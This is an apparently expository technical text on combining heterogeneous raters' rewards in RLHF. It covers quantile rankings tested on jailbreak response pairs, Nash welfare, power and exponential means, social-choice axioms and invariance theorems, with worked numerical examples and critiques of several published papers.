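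A developer can then rank outputs by a low quantile of the distribution. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the 0.01-quantile, below which 1% of the distribution lies. For the mean-and-variance model, this equals μ − 2.33σ, and the coefficient of 2.33 is far above the limit of 1 for two raters. If the model fitted a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 5 to the rewards (2, 12), the quantile would be about −4.6, and the output would lose to one that gave both raters a reward of 1. The true 0.01-quantile of (2, 12) is 2, so the violation of weak Pareto comes from the assumed normal shape, which adds very low rewards that nobody gave.

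The researchers tested the rule on jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers. They used the HH-RLHF comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, but the prompt often revealed which objective applied, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half by the opposite objective. They also used 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, each with one safe and one harmful response. The jailbreak rate is the share of these pairs in which the reward model scores the harmful response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of ordinary test comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the response that human raters found more helpful.

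| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, 0.01-quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 0.01-quantile | Both | **13.4%** | 66.2% |

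Harmful responses to these prompts tend to be helpful in the narrow sense that they do what the user asked. The two objectives conflict on these responses, which widens their distributions and lowers their 0.01-quantiles. For example, when a prompt asked for an article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign, the harmful response had the higher mean but the lower 0.01-quantile.

The evidence is stronger for the categorical model. With the quantile rule, it scored the harmful response higher in 25 of the 187 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model. The mean-and-variance model's figure was 38, close enough to 47 that chance could explain much of the difference. Both new models did worse than the standard one when they ranked responses by mean reward, so the improvement comes from the quantile, not from a better estimate of the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested only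 the reward models and did not train a chatbot with them.

Their measure of hidden context, the share of variation due to the output itself, has this formula:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma(a)^2]}$$

The categorical model gave an $r^2$ of 0.63 for the helpfulness data, 0.53 for the harmlessness data and 0.41 for the mixture. The mean-and-variance model also gave 0.53 for the mixture, so the same value can indicate a single objective in one model and two conflicting objectives in the other. A developer can use $r^2$ to compare datasets under the same model, but no fixed threshold separates single-objective data from mixed data.

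Both losses treat the two rewards in a comparison as independent draws, although the same person judges both outputs. Suppose the rewards for *b* follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, and every rater gives *a* exactly one unit more than *b*, so *a* wins every comparison. If the rewards were drawn independently from the true distributions, *a* would win only 53% of the time, because the gap of 1 is small compared with the standard deviation of the difference, which is about 14. The true distributions don't fit the data, so training will move towards distributions that hardly overlap.

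The assumption is correct when the hidden context is a separate error in judgement for each output, but then the spread measures those errors, not disagreement between people. When raters have lasting preferences, the fitted spread reflects how inconsistently the population orders the outputs. This suited the jailbreak test, where the two objectives often ranked the responses in opposite orders. But a low quantile of the fitted distribution can miss a rater who is badly off under both outputs, because that rater may still rank them the same way as everyone else.

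## Sums of logarithms as Nash welfare, and the rules between mean and minimum

A sum of logarithms lies between the mean and the minimum, because it counts everyone's gains but gives them more weight when the rater's reward is low. For positive rewards,

$$\sum_i \log r_i(a) - \sum_i \log r_i(b) = \sum_i \log \frac{r_i(a)}{r_i(b)} = \log \frac{\prod_i r_i(a)}{\prod_i r_i(b)}$$

The right-hand side is positive exactly when *a* has the larger product, so the sum of logarithms and the product rank outputs identically, and either can be called Nash welfare.

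The middle expression shows that only ratios matter, so doubling one rater's reward offsets halving another's, whatever their levels. The slope of log *r* is 1/*r*, so a small gain counts nine times as much for a rater with a reward of 1 as for a rater with 9. In the earlier example, C (3, 6, 6) ranks above A (9, 9, 1) because the product of its rewards is 108 rather than 81, although A has the higher mean.

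### The axioms on positive rewards

- Strong Pareto holds. If no rater gives *a* less than *b* and at least one gives it more, no ratio is below 1 and at least one is above it.
- Anonymity and IIA hold, because the order of the factors doesn't matter and only the rewards for *a* and *b* enter the formula.
- Independence of unconcerned raters holds. An indifferent rater's ratio is 1, and its logarithm is 0.
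- Reinforcement holds. The sum for a merged group is the total of the two groups' sums.
- Pigou-Dalton holds in its strict form, as shown below.
- Pairwise majority consistency fails. The product ranks C above A, although two of the three raters prefer A.

For the Pigou-Dalton principle, suppose rater *i* has less than rater *j* and receives δ from *j*. Then

$$(r_i + \delta)(r_j - \delta) = r_i r_j + \delta\,(r_j - r_i - \delta)$$

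Since δ is at most half the gap between the two raters, the last term is positive. The other raters' factors are positive and don't change, so the whole product rises. For example, changing (2, 8) to (4, 6) raises the product from 16 to 24.

One reason Zhong and colleagues give for using Nash welfare is that multiplying all of one rater's rewards by a positive number doesn't change the ranking. The number cancels in that rater's ratio, so a rater can't dominate by using larger numbers than everyone else. Dividing rater 3's rewards by ten moves D (1, 2, 19) from first place to last under the mean, but doesn't change the ranking by product. But if rater 3's numbers are large because that rater has more at stake, the ranking by product doesn't reflect that.

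### What fails at zero

The proofs above divide by rewards, so they don't cover a reward of 0. A single reward of 0 makes the product 0, whatever the other rewards are. The vectors (0, 5) and (0, 10) then tie, which violates strong Pareto, and (0, 2, 8) ties with (0, 4, 6), which violates strict Pigou-Dalton. Independence of unconcerned raters fails too. The first rater is indifferent between (0, 5) and (0, 10), but raising that rater's reward from 0 to 1 in both vectors breaks the tie.

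Weak Pareto still holds, because an output that everyone strictly prefers has only positive rewards. Reinforcement still holds when both groups strictly prefer *a*, but the version that covers ties fails. If one group prefers *a* and the other ties the two outputs because one of its members gives both a reward of 0, the merged group also ties them.

Negative rewards are a worse problem because their logarithms are undefined and the product can rank a worse outcome above a better one. For example, (−3, −3), with a product of 9, ranks above (2, 2), with a product of 4.

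A small error in a low reward can change the winner even when the reward is well above zero. If the estimate of rater 3's reward for A is 1.4 instead of 1, A's product rises from 81 to 113 and A overtakes C. The same error in one of A's other two rewards would raise the product only to about 85. Rewards fitted to comparisons have no natural zero and are often negative, so a developer must add a constant to them before taking logarithms. The choice of constant can also change the winner.

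### Three formulas that look alike

Two other formulas combine sums with logarithms, but neither is the Nash welfare of the rewards. The table gives the values of all three for the four outputs, with the highest in each row in bold.

| Formula | A (9, 9, 1) | B (4, 4, 4) | C (3, 6, 6) | D (1, 2, 19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of logs, $\sum_i \log r_i$ | 4.39 | 4.16 | **4.68** | 3.64 |
| Log-sum-exp, $\log \sum_i e^{r_i}$ | 9.69 | 5.10 | 6.72 | **19.00** |
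| Sum of log-sigmoids, $\sum_i \log \sigma(r_i)$ | −0.314 | −0.0545 | **−0.0535** | −0.440 |

Log-sum-exp takes the logarithm after adding, and it approximates the maximum. Its value lies between the highest reward and that reward plus log *n*. It satisfies strong Pareto and reinforcement but violates even the weak form of Pigou-Dalton, since (2, 8) scores 8.00 and (4, 6) scores 6.13. Changing the signs gives $-\log \sum_i e^{-r_i}$, which approximates the minimum. A developer who omits the minus signs will favour the best-off rater instead of the worst-off.

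The sum of log-sigmoids is Nash welfare with each reward *r* replaced by σ(*r*). Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(*r*) is the probability that a rater chooses the output over a reference output with a reward of 0. If raters choose independently, the product of these probabilities is the chance that all of them choose the output. The sum is defined for any reward, because σ is always positive. It also satisfies the same axioms as the sum of logarithms on positive rewards, including strict Pigou-Dalton, because log σ is increasing and its slope always falls.

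A gain in a rater's reward counts for less the higher that reward already is relative to the reference. For a very negative reward, log σ(*r*) is close to *r*, so the rule behaves like the mean. For a high reward, log σ(*r*) is almost flat. A rater who gives an output a reward of 9 would already choose it over the reference 99.99% of the time, so rater 3's reward of 19 does little for D. The rule scores B and C almost equally.

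The Bradley-Terry training loss also contains a sum of log-sigmoids, but it sums over recorded comparisons under one shared reward function, not over raters. Minimising it therefore doesn't maximise the raters' Nash welfare.

### Why the mean is also a product

Averaging rewards amounts to multiplying their exponentials, because $\sum_i r_i = \log \prod_i e^{r_i}$. Weymark used this identity against Harsanyi, and in RLHF the exponentials have a concrete meaning. If we call $s = e^r$ an output's strength, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

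$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{s(a)}{s(a) + s(b)}$$

The mean is therefore the utilitarian rule for rewards and Nash welfare for strengths. It satisfies strict Pigou-Dalton, which favors equalizing transfers, for strength but not for reward. For example, rewards of (2, 8) correspond to strengths of about (7, 2981). Moving 1,000 units of strength to the first rater gives about (1007, 1981) and raises the mean reward from 5 to 7.25. We can't tell from comparisons whether reward or strength better measures how much a rater benefits.

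The same identity has a consequence for the trained policy. Let $\pi_i$ be the best policy for rater *i* alone under the KL penalty, so that $\pi_i(y)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r_i(y)/\beta}$. Multiplying the *n* policies and taking the *n*th root gives

$$\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(y)\Big)^{1/n} \propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{\bar r(y)/\beta},$$

which is the best policy for the mean reward. Suppose β = 1, the reference policy produces *x* and *y* equally often, and two raters give *x* the rewards (3, −6) and *y* the rewards (0, 0). Rater 1's own policy would produce *x* 95% of the time and rater 2's would produce it 0.2% of the time. Switching between the two policies at random would produce *x* in 48% of answers, whereas training on the mean reward produces it in 18%.

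### Two families of means

The mean, the product and the minimum belong to a family called power means, which economists also call isoelastic welfare functions. Zhong and colleagues use them for positive rewards:

$$M_p(r) = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p} \quad (p \le 1,\ p \ne 0), \qquad M_0(r) = \Big(\prod_i r_i\Big)^{1/n}$$

The power mean with exponent *p* is the arithmetic mean when *p* = 1 and the geometric mean, which is Nash welfare, when *p* = 0. As *p* falls towards −∞, it approaches the minimum.

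Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, use exponential means instead, which also accept negative rewards:

$$E_\alpha(r) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{\alpha r_i}\Big) \quad (\alpha \ne 0), \qquad E_0(r) = \bar r$$

The six axioms for this family are strong Pareto, anonymity, continuity, independence of unconcerned raters, the Pigou-Dalton principle and translation independence. Translation independence requires that adding the same constant to all rewards leave the ranking unchanged. Replacing it with scale independence, which requires that multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leave the ranking unchanged, gives the power means.

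With at least three raters, the other axioms already reduce the rule to a sum $\sum_i w(r_i)$, by the classical result mentioned earlier, and this single axiom then decides the family by restricting *w*. If adding any constant *c* to every reward never changes the ranking, then $w(r + c)$ must equal a positive multiple of $w(r)$ plus a constant. The only continuous increasing functions that satisfy this for every *c* are linear and exponential ones, which give the mean and the other exponential means. For scale independence, we can write each reward as $r = e^t$. Multiplying all rewards by the same factor then adds a constant to *t*, so *w* must be linear or exponential in *t*, which makes it a logarithm or a power in terms of *r*.

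The two families are the same family on two scales, because the exponential mean of the rewards with parameter α is the logarithm of the power mean of the strengths with *p* = α. At α = 0, it is the mean of the rewards, which corresponds to Nash welfare of the strengths. At α = 1, it is log-sum-exp minus the constant log *n*, which is utilitarian in the strengths.

### Conditions on the exponential means

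Some of Park and colleagues' claims about their family need qualifying. They allow α to be any number, but positive values violate Pigou-Dalton. With α = 1, (2, 8) scores 7.31 and (4, 6) scores 5.43, so the rule prefers the unequal vector. With α = −1, the scores are 2.69 and 4.57. The principle holds strictly for α below 0 and only weakly at 0. (The formula that Park and colleagues print for the axiom has both raters' rewards change by the same amount in the same direction, which isn't a transfer and is presumably a misprint.)

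They also state translation independence with a separate constant for each rater, but unless α = 0, the property holds only when the constant is the same for all raters. With α = −1, suppose the raters give output *a* rewards of (2, 8) and output *b* rewards of (3, 3). The rule ranks *b* higher, by 3.00 to 2.69. Adding 5 to rater 1's rewards for both outputs gives (7, 8) and (8, 3), and *a* now ranks higher, by 7.38 to 3.69. The version with separate constants is the zero independence described earlier, and the mean is the only one of these rules that satisfies it.

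As α falls to −∞, the formula's value tends to the minimum, which lacks leximin's tie-breaking, although Park and colleagues describe the limit as based on leximin. For any given pair of vectors, though, a sufficiently negative α gives the same ranking as leximin. If both vectors are sorted from lowest to highest and *g* is the gap at the first position where they differ, any α below −(log *n*)/*g* is enough. With 100 raters and a gap of 0.1, this bound is about −46, and it becomes more negative as the gap shrinks.

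A final claim concerns a second version of the formula,

$$E'_\alpha(r) = \frac{1}{n\alpha}\sum_i \big(e^{\alpha r_i} - 1\big).$$

Park and colleagues call the two versions equivalent for finding the best policy, because one is an increasing function of the other. Both versions rank single outputs identically, so they lead to the same choice when a policy can give the top-ranked answer to each prompt. Under a KL penalty, the sizes of the gaps between outputs' scores also matter. With α = −0.5, output C leads B by 0.459 in the first version and by 0.056 in the second. If B and C start out equally likely and β = 0.1, training makes C about 99 times as likely as B with the first version, but only 1.7 times as likely with the second.

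### The four outputs under both families

The table recomputes the earlier example. The first row belongs to both families.

| Rule | A (9, 9, 1) | B (4, 4, 4) | C (3, 6, 6) | D (1, 2, 19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (α = 0 or *p* = 1) | 6.33 | 4.00 | 5.00 | **7.33** |
| Exponential, α = −0.1 | **5.57** | 4.00 | 4.90 | 4.71 |
| Exponential, α = −0.5 | 3.13 | 4.00 | **4.46** | 2.25 |
| Exponential, α = −2 | 1.55 | **4.00** | 3.55 | 1.49 |
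| Power, *p* = 0.5 | **5.44** | 4.00 | 4.89 | 5.10 |
| Power, *p* = 0 (Nash) | 4.33 | 4.00 | **4.76** | 3.36 |
| Power, *p* = −4 | 1.32 | **4.00** | 3.83 | 1.30 |

In both families, the winner changes from D to A to C to B as the parameter falls. For the exponential means, D wins only while α is above about −0.04. A wins between −0.04 and −0.20, C between −0.20 and −1.01, and B below −1.01. So although D wins under the mean, a slight aversion to inequality is enough to make it lose.

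These thresholds depend on the units of the reward. Halving every reward has the same effect on the ranking as halving α, so a developer who rescales a reward model must adjust α to match. The exponent *p* needs no such adjustment, but power means depend on where zero is on the reward scale.

### Pooling probabilities

A developer can also ask raters for probabilities. In Park and colleagues' version, each rater *i* divides a total probability of 1 among several answers, according to how strongly they favour each. The pooled probability of answer *a* is proportional to

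$$\Big(\sum_i P_i(a)^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/\alpha}.$$

With α = 1, the pool is the average of the raters' probabilities for an answer. With α = 0, the rule uses their geometric mean, and as α falls to −∞, it uses the lowest probability any rater gives the answer.

Park and colleagues connect this rule to the exponential means through the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options by making $P_i(a)$ proportional to $e^{r_i(a)}$. They conclude that pooling gives the same probabilities as combining the rewards with $E_\alpha$ and then applying the model. Their proof writes $r_i(a) = \log P_i(a) + C_i$ and treats $C_i$ as equal for all raters, on the grounds that the raters' rewards share a bound. But $C_i$ is the logarithm of $\sum_a e^{r_i(a)}$, which can differ between raters even when their rewards share a bound.

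Pooling the raters' probabilities and combining their rewards first can select different answers. In one example, rater 1 gives two answers rewards of 0 and 3, and raters 2 and 3 each give them 1 and 0. Rater 1 therefore assigns the first answer a probability of 4.7%, and the other two each assign it 73.1%. With α = 1, pooling gives the first answer 50.3%, while combining the rewards first gives it 22.6%. Pooling gives each rater the same total probability to distribute, which limits the influence of rater 1's strong preference. The claimed equivalence holds at α = 0, where the normalizing constants cancel and the geometric pool corresponds to the mean reward.

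Pooling by the lowest probability is easy to manipulate. In Park and colleagues' example, one rater gives two answers the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and all the others give them 0.2 and 0.8. If everyone reports honestly, the lowest values are 0.2 and 0.4, which rescale to 1/3 and 2/3. If the first rater reports 13/15 and 2/15 instead, the lowest values are 0.2 and 2/15, which rescale to that rater's true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, however many others disagree.

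The proposed remedy is to charge each rater according to how far their report moves the result away from the other raters' reports. Honesty is then the best strategy whatever the others do, provided that raters care only about the charge and how close the result is to their own opinion. Developers could deduct the charge from paid annotators' wages, but people who volunteer feedback on a chatbot's answers would probably not accept one.

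### Estimating the rewards before multiplying them

The discussion so far has assumed exact rewards. Zhong and colleagues analyse an algorithm that estimates them from comparisons and then maximises Nash welfare at the policy level. It assumes that each of *M* parties supplies *n* comparisons and that the developer knows which party made each one.

The algorithm starts from *d* features of each prompt and output, such as the internal representation in a pretrained language model. It condenses these into the *k* features that all parties share, and builds a confidence set around each party's fitted weights, which contains the true weights with high probability. It then scores every candidate policy by

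$$\hat J(\pi) = \min_{\theta_1, \dots, \theta_M}\ \prod_{m=1}^{M} \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[r_{\theta_m}(x, \pi(x))\big]\Big)^{1/M},$$

where each $\theta_m$ ranges over party *m*'s confidence set, and selects the policy with the highest score. A fixed constant added to all rewards keeps every factor positive.

Because the factors are positive and the confidence sets are separate, this score is the geometric mean of the parties' lowest plausible expected rewards. Parties with little data get extra weight, but less than under the minimum. In the earlier example with cautious estimates of 4.9 and 4.5, the minimum gives all the weight to the second party, while under the product a small gain for that party counts only 9% more than the same gain for the first.

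Zhong and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the selected policy's true Nash welfare falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

$$C^{*}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(k^2 + \frac{d\,k^2 \log d}{M} + \log\frac{M}{\delta}\Big)}.$$

Here *C*\* is large when the comparisons contain little information about the outputs the best policy would produce. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per party halves the bound. The middle term shrinks as *M* grows, because every party's data help identify the shared features. With *d* = 4,096, *k* = 5, *M* = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bracket is about 890, whereas fitting each party separately would replace it with a figure on the order of 4,096.

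However, the theorem also requires *n* to be much larger than *d*. With 4,096 features, every party would have to supply many thousands of comparisons before the guarantee applied. The five busiest annotators in Park and colleagues' summarisation data each labelled at least 5,373 comparisons. Few individuals label that many, so the result fits large stakeholder groups better than single raters.

The same bound holds for the mean and the minimum. Zhong and colleagues infer that the choice of welfare function mainly determines the social goal and hardly affects how hard the rewards are to learn. This is true of how fast the error falls with more data, but the constant factor also matters, and for the product it grows as rewards approach zero. If two parties' expected rewards are 0.01 and 100, their geometric mean is 1. Overestimating the first by 0.01 raises the geometric mean by about 0.41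 but the ordinary mean by only 0.005.

The selected policy is also approximately Pareto efficient, meaning that no alternative can raise one party's expected reward by more than a share τ without lowering another's. The bound on τ is *M* times the bound above, so it quickly becomes uninformative as the number of parties grows.

All these guarantees compare the policy only with deterministic ones, which always give the same answer to a prompt. The restriction matters in Zhong and colleagues' earlier example, where two halves of a population give three outputs the rewards (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Nash welfare selects the compromise, (½, ½), because the other two products are 0. But a policy that chose between the two extremes at random, with equal probability, would also give each half an expected reward of ½, so it would tie with the compromise if the product were taken over expected rewards.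 Chatbots normally sample their answers, so a developer who wants the compromise should apply the product to the rewards for each output.

### Experiments that compare the rules

An early test on a large language model found no difference between welfare functions. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, asked small groups of people in the UK for their written opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A 70-billion-parameter model then drafted 16 statements that the group might endorse. A reward model used each member's opinion to predict how much that member would agree with each statement. The researchers combined these predictions with a power mean to select one statement, assuming for simplicity that the predictions were comparable between people.

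Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference between the welfare functions they tested in either the average or the lowest rating that participants gave the selected statements, even though the mean should favor a higher average and the minimum a higher lowest rating. A likely reason is that one model generated all 16 candidates to win the same group's agreement. If one statement is best for every member, every rule that satisfies weak Pareto selects it. Errors in the predicted ratings would also obscure any remaining differences.

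Another of their findings suggests that whose opinions were included mattered more than which formula combined them. When the researchers silently left some members' opinions out of the drafting, those members were more likely to disagree with the result.

*Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) compares explicit rules with a language model's own judgement in programmes that allocate scarce help, such as health workers' time. A health worker might ask the system to put both low-income and older people first. A language model writes many candidate reward functions as code, and a separate program scores each candidate on each part of the request. Under the explicit rules, the system chooses a candidate by the mean, product or minimum of its scores. The "raters" here are parts of one request instead of people.

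An earlier system left the choice to the language model, which sometimes picked a function when another candidate was better for both groups. A rule that satisfies weak Pareto avoids this error if the scores are accurate. Verma and colleagues report that their method selected more effective and better balanced functions than methods that relied on the language model alone. That result supports using an explicit rule, but not any particular one.

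Park and colleagues trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, combining rewards for accuracy, coverage and coherence using exponential means with α at −∞, −1, 0, 1 and ∞. The inputs were again objectives rather than people. They published sample summaries from each setting but didn't measure how the settings differed. The samples vary in wording and accuracy, but there are too few to show whether α caused the variation.

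Zhong and colleagues tested their algorithm in a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters, three prompts and nine possible answers. Half the parties supplied twice as many comparisons as the other half. The algorithm came closer to the best possible Nash welfare than either separate reward models for each party or a single pooled model. Giving all parties equal weight in the pooled model didn't close the gap, because one reward function couldn't represent three clusters with different preferences. The policy chosen for its Nash welfare also beat the pooled one on the mean and the minimum. The advantage therefore came largely from keeping the parties' rewards separate, which any of the three rules would allow.

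The language-model experiments on the minimum have a similar limitation. Chakraborty and colleagues changed both the reward estimates and the rule, while Mukherjee and colleagues, in 2025, changed only the estimates. To measure the effect of the rule alone, a developer would have to fit each rater's rewards once, train one policy per rule on those rewards, and have the same raters judge the results. The test would also need prompts on which the rules select different answers, since Bakker and colleagues' result shows how easily the rules can agree.

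## What the reward numbers must mean

In the examples so far, every reward was exact and comparable between raters. Some features of real rewards may mean nothing, such as where each rater's scale starts. Economists test whether a rule relies on such a feature by changing the feature and checking whether the rule's ranking changes. If the ranking never changes, the rule is invariant to that change. The fewer changes a rule is invariant to, the more a developer must know about how different raters' rewards compare.

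### Which changes leave the ranking the same

- A separate shift adds a constant $c_i$ to all of rater *i*'s rewards. The constant can differ between raters.
- A separate rescaling multiplies all of rater *i*'s rewards by a positive number $k_i$. Endriss compares this to people who measure their utility in dollars or in euros.
- A common increasing transformation applies the same increasing function, such as the square root, to everyone's rewards. Endriss's example is a tax rule that nobody knows yet, except that a higher gross income will leave a higher net income.

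Adding the same constant to everyone's rewards, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, is a special case of a common increasing transformation.

The table shows the winner under each rule after several changes to the earlier outputs A (9, 9, 1), B (4, 4, 4), C (3, 6, 6) and D (1, 2, 19). Winners that differ from the original are in bold.

| Change | Mean | Median | Minimum | Product |
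|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | D | A | B | C |
| Add 10 to every reward | D | A | B | **A** |
| Add 100 to every reward | D | A | B | **D** |
| Add 10 to rater 1's rewards only | D | **D** | **C** | C |
| Divide rater 3's rewards by 10 | **A** | A | **D** | C |
| Take the square root of every reward | **A** | A | B | C |

As shown earlier, separate shifts cancel under the mean and separate rescalings cancel under the product. The mean requires comparable units, because a gain of one must mean the same for every rater, and the product requires a meaningful zero for each rater. In the fourth row, C still wins under the product only because the shift is small. Adding more than 35 to rater 1's rewards makes D the winner. The minimum and the median compare one rater's level with another's. Applying the same increasing transformation to every rater's rewards keeps them all in the same order, so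 it can't change the winner under these two rules, but changing only one rater's numbers can.

The other rules require the reward numbers to mean more. Tail averages and the standard-deviation penalty are invariant to a common shift and a common rescaling, but to none of the three broader changes. The variance penalty and the exponential means other than the ordinary mean are invariant only to a common shift. Power means between the mean and the product are invariant to a common rescaling but not to a common shift.

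### The classical theorems

The economists d'Aspremont and Gevers treat invariance axioms as a way to exclude information that isn't ethically relevant. A rule should be invariant to any change that makes no meaningful difference, and this requirement can eliminate nearly every rule. The theorems below all assume at least three outputs, unrestricted domain and IIA.

In 1977, d'Aspremont and Gevers proved that the mean is the only rule that satisfies anonymity and Pareto and keeps the same ranking when each rater's rewards are shifted by a separate constant and all rewards are multiplied by the same positive factor. The chain of ties between vectors with equal totals, described earlier, explains why. The theorem assumes that units of reward are comparable across raters but levels are not.

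If rewards are positive and each rater's can be rescaled separately, the same argument singles out the product. Take the vectors (2, 8) and (4, 4). Dividing rater 1's rewards by 2 and rater 2's by 4 gives (1, 2) and (2, 1), which must tie under anonymity. Since rescaling can't change the ranking, the rule must also tie the original vectors, as the product does. This argument needs a meaningful zero. *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (Kaneko and Nakamura, 1979) supplies one by assuming an "origin", a state that is among the worst for everybody, and measures each person's utility as a gain over it. A developer might use gibberish as the origin for a chatbot, but some raters would prefer gibberish to working instructions for a weapon, so it isn't among the worst outputs for them.

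Invariance to common increasing transformations prevents a rule from trading off gains at one reward level against losses at another. Suppose switching outputs raises the lowest reward from 1 to 2 and cuts the highest from 10 to 3. A suitable transformation can make the gain much larger or much smaller than the loss, so the rule can't weigh them by size. Building on work by Gevers, Roberts proved in 1980 that a rule with this invariance, anonymity and weak Pareto must be a positional dictatorship, which follows the reward at one fixed rank, such as the lowest, except when breaking ties. D'Aspremont and Gevers showed that leximin is the only such rule that also satisfies strong Pareto, independence of unconcerned raters and a mild condition in favour of equality.

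In 1976, Peter Hammond derived leximin from strong Pareto, anonymity and an equity axiom. If rater *i* is worse off than rater *j* under both *a* and *b*, *i* prefers *a*, *j* prefers *b*, and everyone else is indifferent, the equity axiom ranks *a* higher, however small *i*'s gain and however large *j*'s loss. The axiom concerns only two raters at a time, but applying it repeatedly can let one rater's small gain outweigh large losses to several others. For example, it ranks (1.5, 3, 100) above (1, 100, 100), and (2, 3, 3) above (1.5, 3, 100). By transitivity, (2, 3, 3) ranks above (1, 100, 100), although one rater gains only 1 and the other two each lose 97.

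Another theorem of Roberts's covers rewards that share a zero and a unit, both chosen arbitrarily. With weak Pareto and a continuity condition, the score must have the form

$$W(r) = \bar r + g(r_1 - \bar r, \dots, r_n - \bar r),$$

where doubling every deviation from the mean doubles *g*. The standard-deviation penalty fits this form, as do the minimum, the quantiles and the tail averages. The variance penalty doesn't, because doubling the deviations quadruples the penalty.

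If there are at least three raters and the rule is continuous and anonymous, adding independence of unconcerned raters leaves the mean as the only possible rule. Of the exponential means described earlier, only the ordinary mean is also invariant to a common rescaling of the rewards. A developer who wants a rule that has some aversion to inequality and ignores unconcerned raters must therefore justify a particular zero or unit for the rewards.

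### What comparisons reveal about zero

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) models each choice as a comparison between two utilities with random noise added. The probability of choosing *a* over *b* then depends on the difference in utility divided by the scale of the noise, τ. If this scale can differ between raters, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to rater *i*'s choices can at best recover

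$$r_i(x, a) = \frac{u_i(x, a)}{\tau_i} + c_i(x),$$

where *x* is the prompt, $u_i$ is the rater's utility and $c_i(x)$ can be any number that doesn't depend on the output.

The constant can differ between prompts because raters compare only answers to the same prompt. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that a dataset that compares poems only with poems and code only with code gives no basis for comparing the utility of a poem with that of a piece of code. The same problem can arise within one prompt if a rater's comparisons don't connect all the outputs. For example, if a rater has compared only *a* with *b* and *c* with *d*, we learn nothing about the gap between *a* and *c*.

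These constants cancel when answers are compared by their mean reward. They also don't affect a policy trained on the mean, because they multiply every answer's weight by the same factor, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. But they can determine the result under the minimum. MaxMin-RLHF repeatedly selects the group with the lowest expected reward. If each group's reward model is trained only on comparisons, that selection depends partly on constants set by the models' starting weights and regularisation (a penalty on extreme parameters), so showing that the group is the worst-off requires further evidence.

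The product has the same problem. Zhong and colleagues note that the constant their algorithm adds to all rewards cancels out of every comparison, but different constants may lead to different welfare-maximising policies. Their guarantees hold for one fixed constant.

In the example with four outputs, C wins if the added constant is below about 0.9, A wins between 0.9 and 14.3, and D wins above 14.3. D wins for large constants because the logarithm of the reward plus the constant is then almost linear in the reward, so the product ranks outputs nearly as the mean does. A developer who intends to use Nash welfare but adds a very large constant to make sure that no reward is negative will therefore get something close to the utilitarian rule. If the rewards have no lower bound, no constant can guarantee that they are all nonnegative. Cousins makes a similar point about machine-learning losses,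 which have no clearly neutral conversion into utility.

### Consistent raters count for more

A fitted reward is measured in units of the rater's own noise, τ. Suppose raters 1 and 2 would each gain 2 units of utility from *a* rather than *b*, and rater 3 would gain 3 from *b* rather than *a*. Total utility favours *a*. But if τ is 2 for the first two raters and 1 for the third, dividing by τ gives fitted gaps of 1, 1 and −3, and the mean reward favours *b*. Raters 1 and 2 choose *a* 73% of the time and rater 3 chooses *b* 95% of the time, and averaging the rewards counts rater 3's consistency as strength of preference.

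This effect has no limit. If a rater chooses *b* in 19 of 20 repeated comparisons, the best-fitting gap is ln 19 ≈ 2.9. If the rater chooses *b* all 20 times, a larger gap always fits better, so the developer's regularisation determines how much that rater counts.

As with raters who submit more comparisons, the extra weight is easy to defend if everyone is estimating the same thing, but not if their preferences differ. Assuming all raters are equally noisy would make the units comparable, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes them as differing in expertise and attention. Statisticians often give each rater a "rationality" parameter that multiplies the reward gap. This parameter can be estimated if all raters share one reward function, but if each has a separate one, doubling a rater's parameter and halving their rewards predicts the same choices.

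The survey also notes that a rater may be reliable on some prompts and unreliable on others. The product still works when each rater's rewards are in a different unit, but not when a rater's unit also varies by prompt. If a developer averages a rater's rewards over prompts before multiplying, the prompts on which that rater is most consistent dominate the average.

### Normalising over the candidates

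The usual fix rescales each rater's rewards using the outputs being compared, which can violate IIA, as an earlier example showed. Suppose also that raters 1 and 2 give *a* 1 and *b* 0, while rater 3 gives *a* 0 and *b* 1, so *a* has the higher mean. The raters then give a third output, *c*, rewards of −9, −9 and 0.5. Rescaling each rater's rewards to run from 0 to 1 gives raters 1 and 2 rewards of 1 for *a* and 0.9 for *b*, and leaves rater 3's unchanged, so *b* now has the highest mean. Standardising, which subtracts each rater's mean and divides by the standard deviation, has the same effect.

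| Score | Without *c*: *a*, *b* | With *c*: *a*, *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the original rewards | **0.67**, 0.33 | **0.67**, 0.33 |
| Mean after rescaling to 0–1 | **0.67**, 0.33 | 0.67, **0.93** |
| Sum after standardising | **0.71**, −0.71 | 0.33, **1.97** |

Output *c* widens the range of raters 1 and 2's rewards, which shrinks the gap between *a* and *b* on their standardised scale. After standardisation, one unit of rater 3's original reward counts 11 times as much as one unit of rater 1's.

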